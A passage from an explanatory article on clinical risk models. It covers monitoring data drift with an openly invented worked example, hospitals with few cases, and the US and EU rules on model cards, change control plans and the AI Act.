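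### A monitoring example with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital admits 120 patients and records 40,000 events a day. During the silent run, 4.0% of events had codes outside the model's vocabulary, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points from day to day. Doctors measured lactate in 30% of admissions, or 36 a day.

The hospital sets its alarms three standard deviations from normal. For the out-of-vocabulary rate, that means above 5.5%. For an input that a share $p$ of $n$ patients have, the lower limit is

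$$np - 3\sqrt{np(1-p)} = 36 - 3\sqrt{120 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 21.$$

The hospital also tracks the median lactate. Four different changes then produce these readings:

| Change | Out-of-vocabulary rate | Admissions with lactate per day | Median lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 36 | 1.6 |
| The laboratory gives lactate a new code | 4.2% | 0 | None |
| Only the emergency department's analysers get a new code | 4.0% | 27 | About 1.6 |
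| A charting upgrade renames 3,000 infusion events a day | 11.5% | 36 | 1.6 |
| The laboratory switches from mmol/L to mg/dL | 4.0% | 36 | 14.4 |

Losing every lactate result barely changes the out-of-vocabulary rate, because lactate makes up only about 60 of the 40,000 events, but the alarm on lactate goes off the same day. That alarm does not detect the renamed infusions, which clearly raise the out-of-vocabulary rate. Neither measure detects the change of unit, so each numeric input also needs an alarm on its typical value.

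The emergency department's new code is the hardest to detect. Admissions with a lactate result average 27 a day, and the count falls below the daily limit of 21 on only about 8% of days. Over a week, the hospital expects 252 such admissions and raises an alarm if the count falls below 212. The actual average is 189, so a weekly check has about a 97% chance of detecting the change.

More alarms mean more false ones. If the model has 150 inputs and each has a 0.135% chance of falling below its limit on a normal day, the hospital would get a false alarm about every five days. Weekly checks would reduce that to about one every five weeks. Weekends and influenza seasons make real rates vary more than this calculation assumes, so comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks is better.

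Monitoring should also trigger an alert when an input becomes more common, because a new testing protocol can change what a test order indicates about a patient without any code going missing.

The hospital can test planned changes without waiting for an alarm. It can process the raw records of a few hundred past patients with the old and the new software and compare the predicted risks. Any difference comes from the software, because the patients are the same, and the test needs no outcomes. Code sets change on known dates, such as the ICD-10-CM revision each October, so staff can look up the new codes beforehand. Old records won't contain those codes, so staff have to add them to a few artificial patients for the test.

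### Hospitals with little data

Krefeld was the smallest of the four German hospitals. It specialises in psychiatry, has no intensive care unit and supplied only six years of records, which had no data on drugs or vital signs. Its AUROC for sepsis on the admission day was still 0.854. Sun and colleagues partly blame the missing inputs for its lower scores at discharge, but hiding vital signs at the other hospitals lowered scores by at most 0.003. Krefeld's shortage of cases is a likelier explanation.

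Krefeld's sepsis model had 8,256 training records, half of them with sepsis, which is more than many hospitals could supply. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and an outcome that affects 3% of them has 60 cases a year. It would need about 20 months to collect 100 cases, the minimum for a rough check of the average risk, and could not train its own network.

Such a hospital can still do much of the vocabulary work, because checking coverage, mappings and missing inputs requires no outcomes. It can calibrate the model with the single multiplier, which needs only the local outcome rate. It could also pool its outcomes with those of similar hospitals, though hospitals with the same record system may still use different codes, as the German hospitals show. If none of this is possible, a simple clinical score that staff can calculate by hand may be safer, since they will notice when one of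 its few inputs is missing.

### What the rules require

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software. A rule from ONC (2024) revised the certification criterion for decision support. According to the blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it from January 2025. This information included the tool's intended population, training data, validation and monitoring plans. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

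Both duties end on 28 December 2026. ONC's proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and the requirement for these "model cards". The final rule, published under the same title on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still drops the model card requirement.

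ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were hospital staff who buy and oversee software. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and request them again with every model update. As the post describes them, the items do not include a list of every code that a model recognises, so a hospital should ask for that too.

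The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device, but many decision-support tools in record systems do not. In December 2024 it finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans, which cover planned changes to AI models. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes, the tests each must pass and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan should state whether a change will be the same everywhere or differ between sites, so it could cover retraining at each hospital. The guidance only makes recommendations to manufacturers and does not require hospitals to validate a model locally.

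The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) comes closer to such a duty. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training data to reflect the setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Article 13 requires instructions that include, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system and controls its input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. None of these articles mentions codes or sets a limit on missing inputs.

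These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, including emergency triage of patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.
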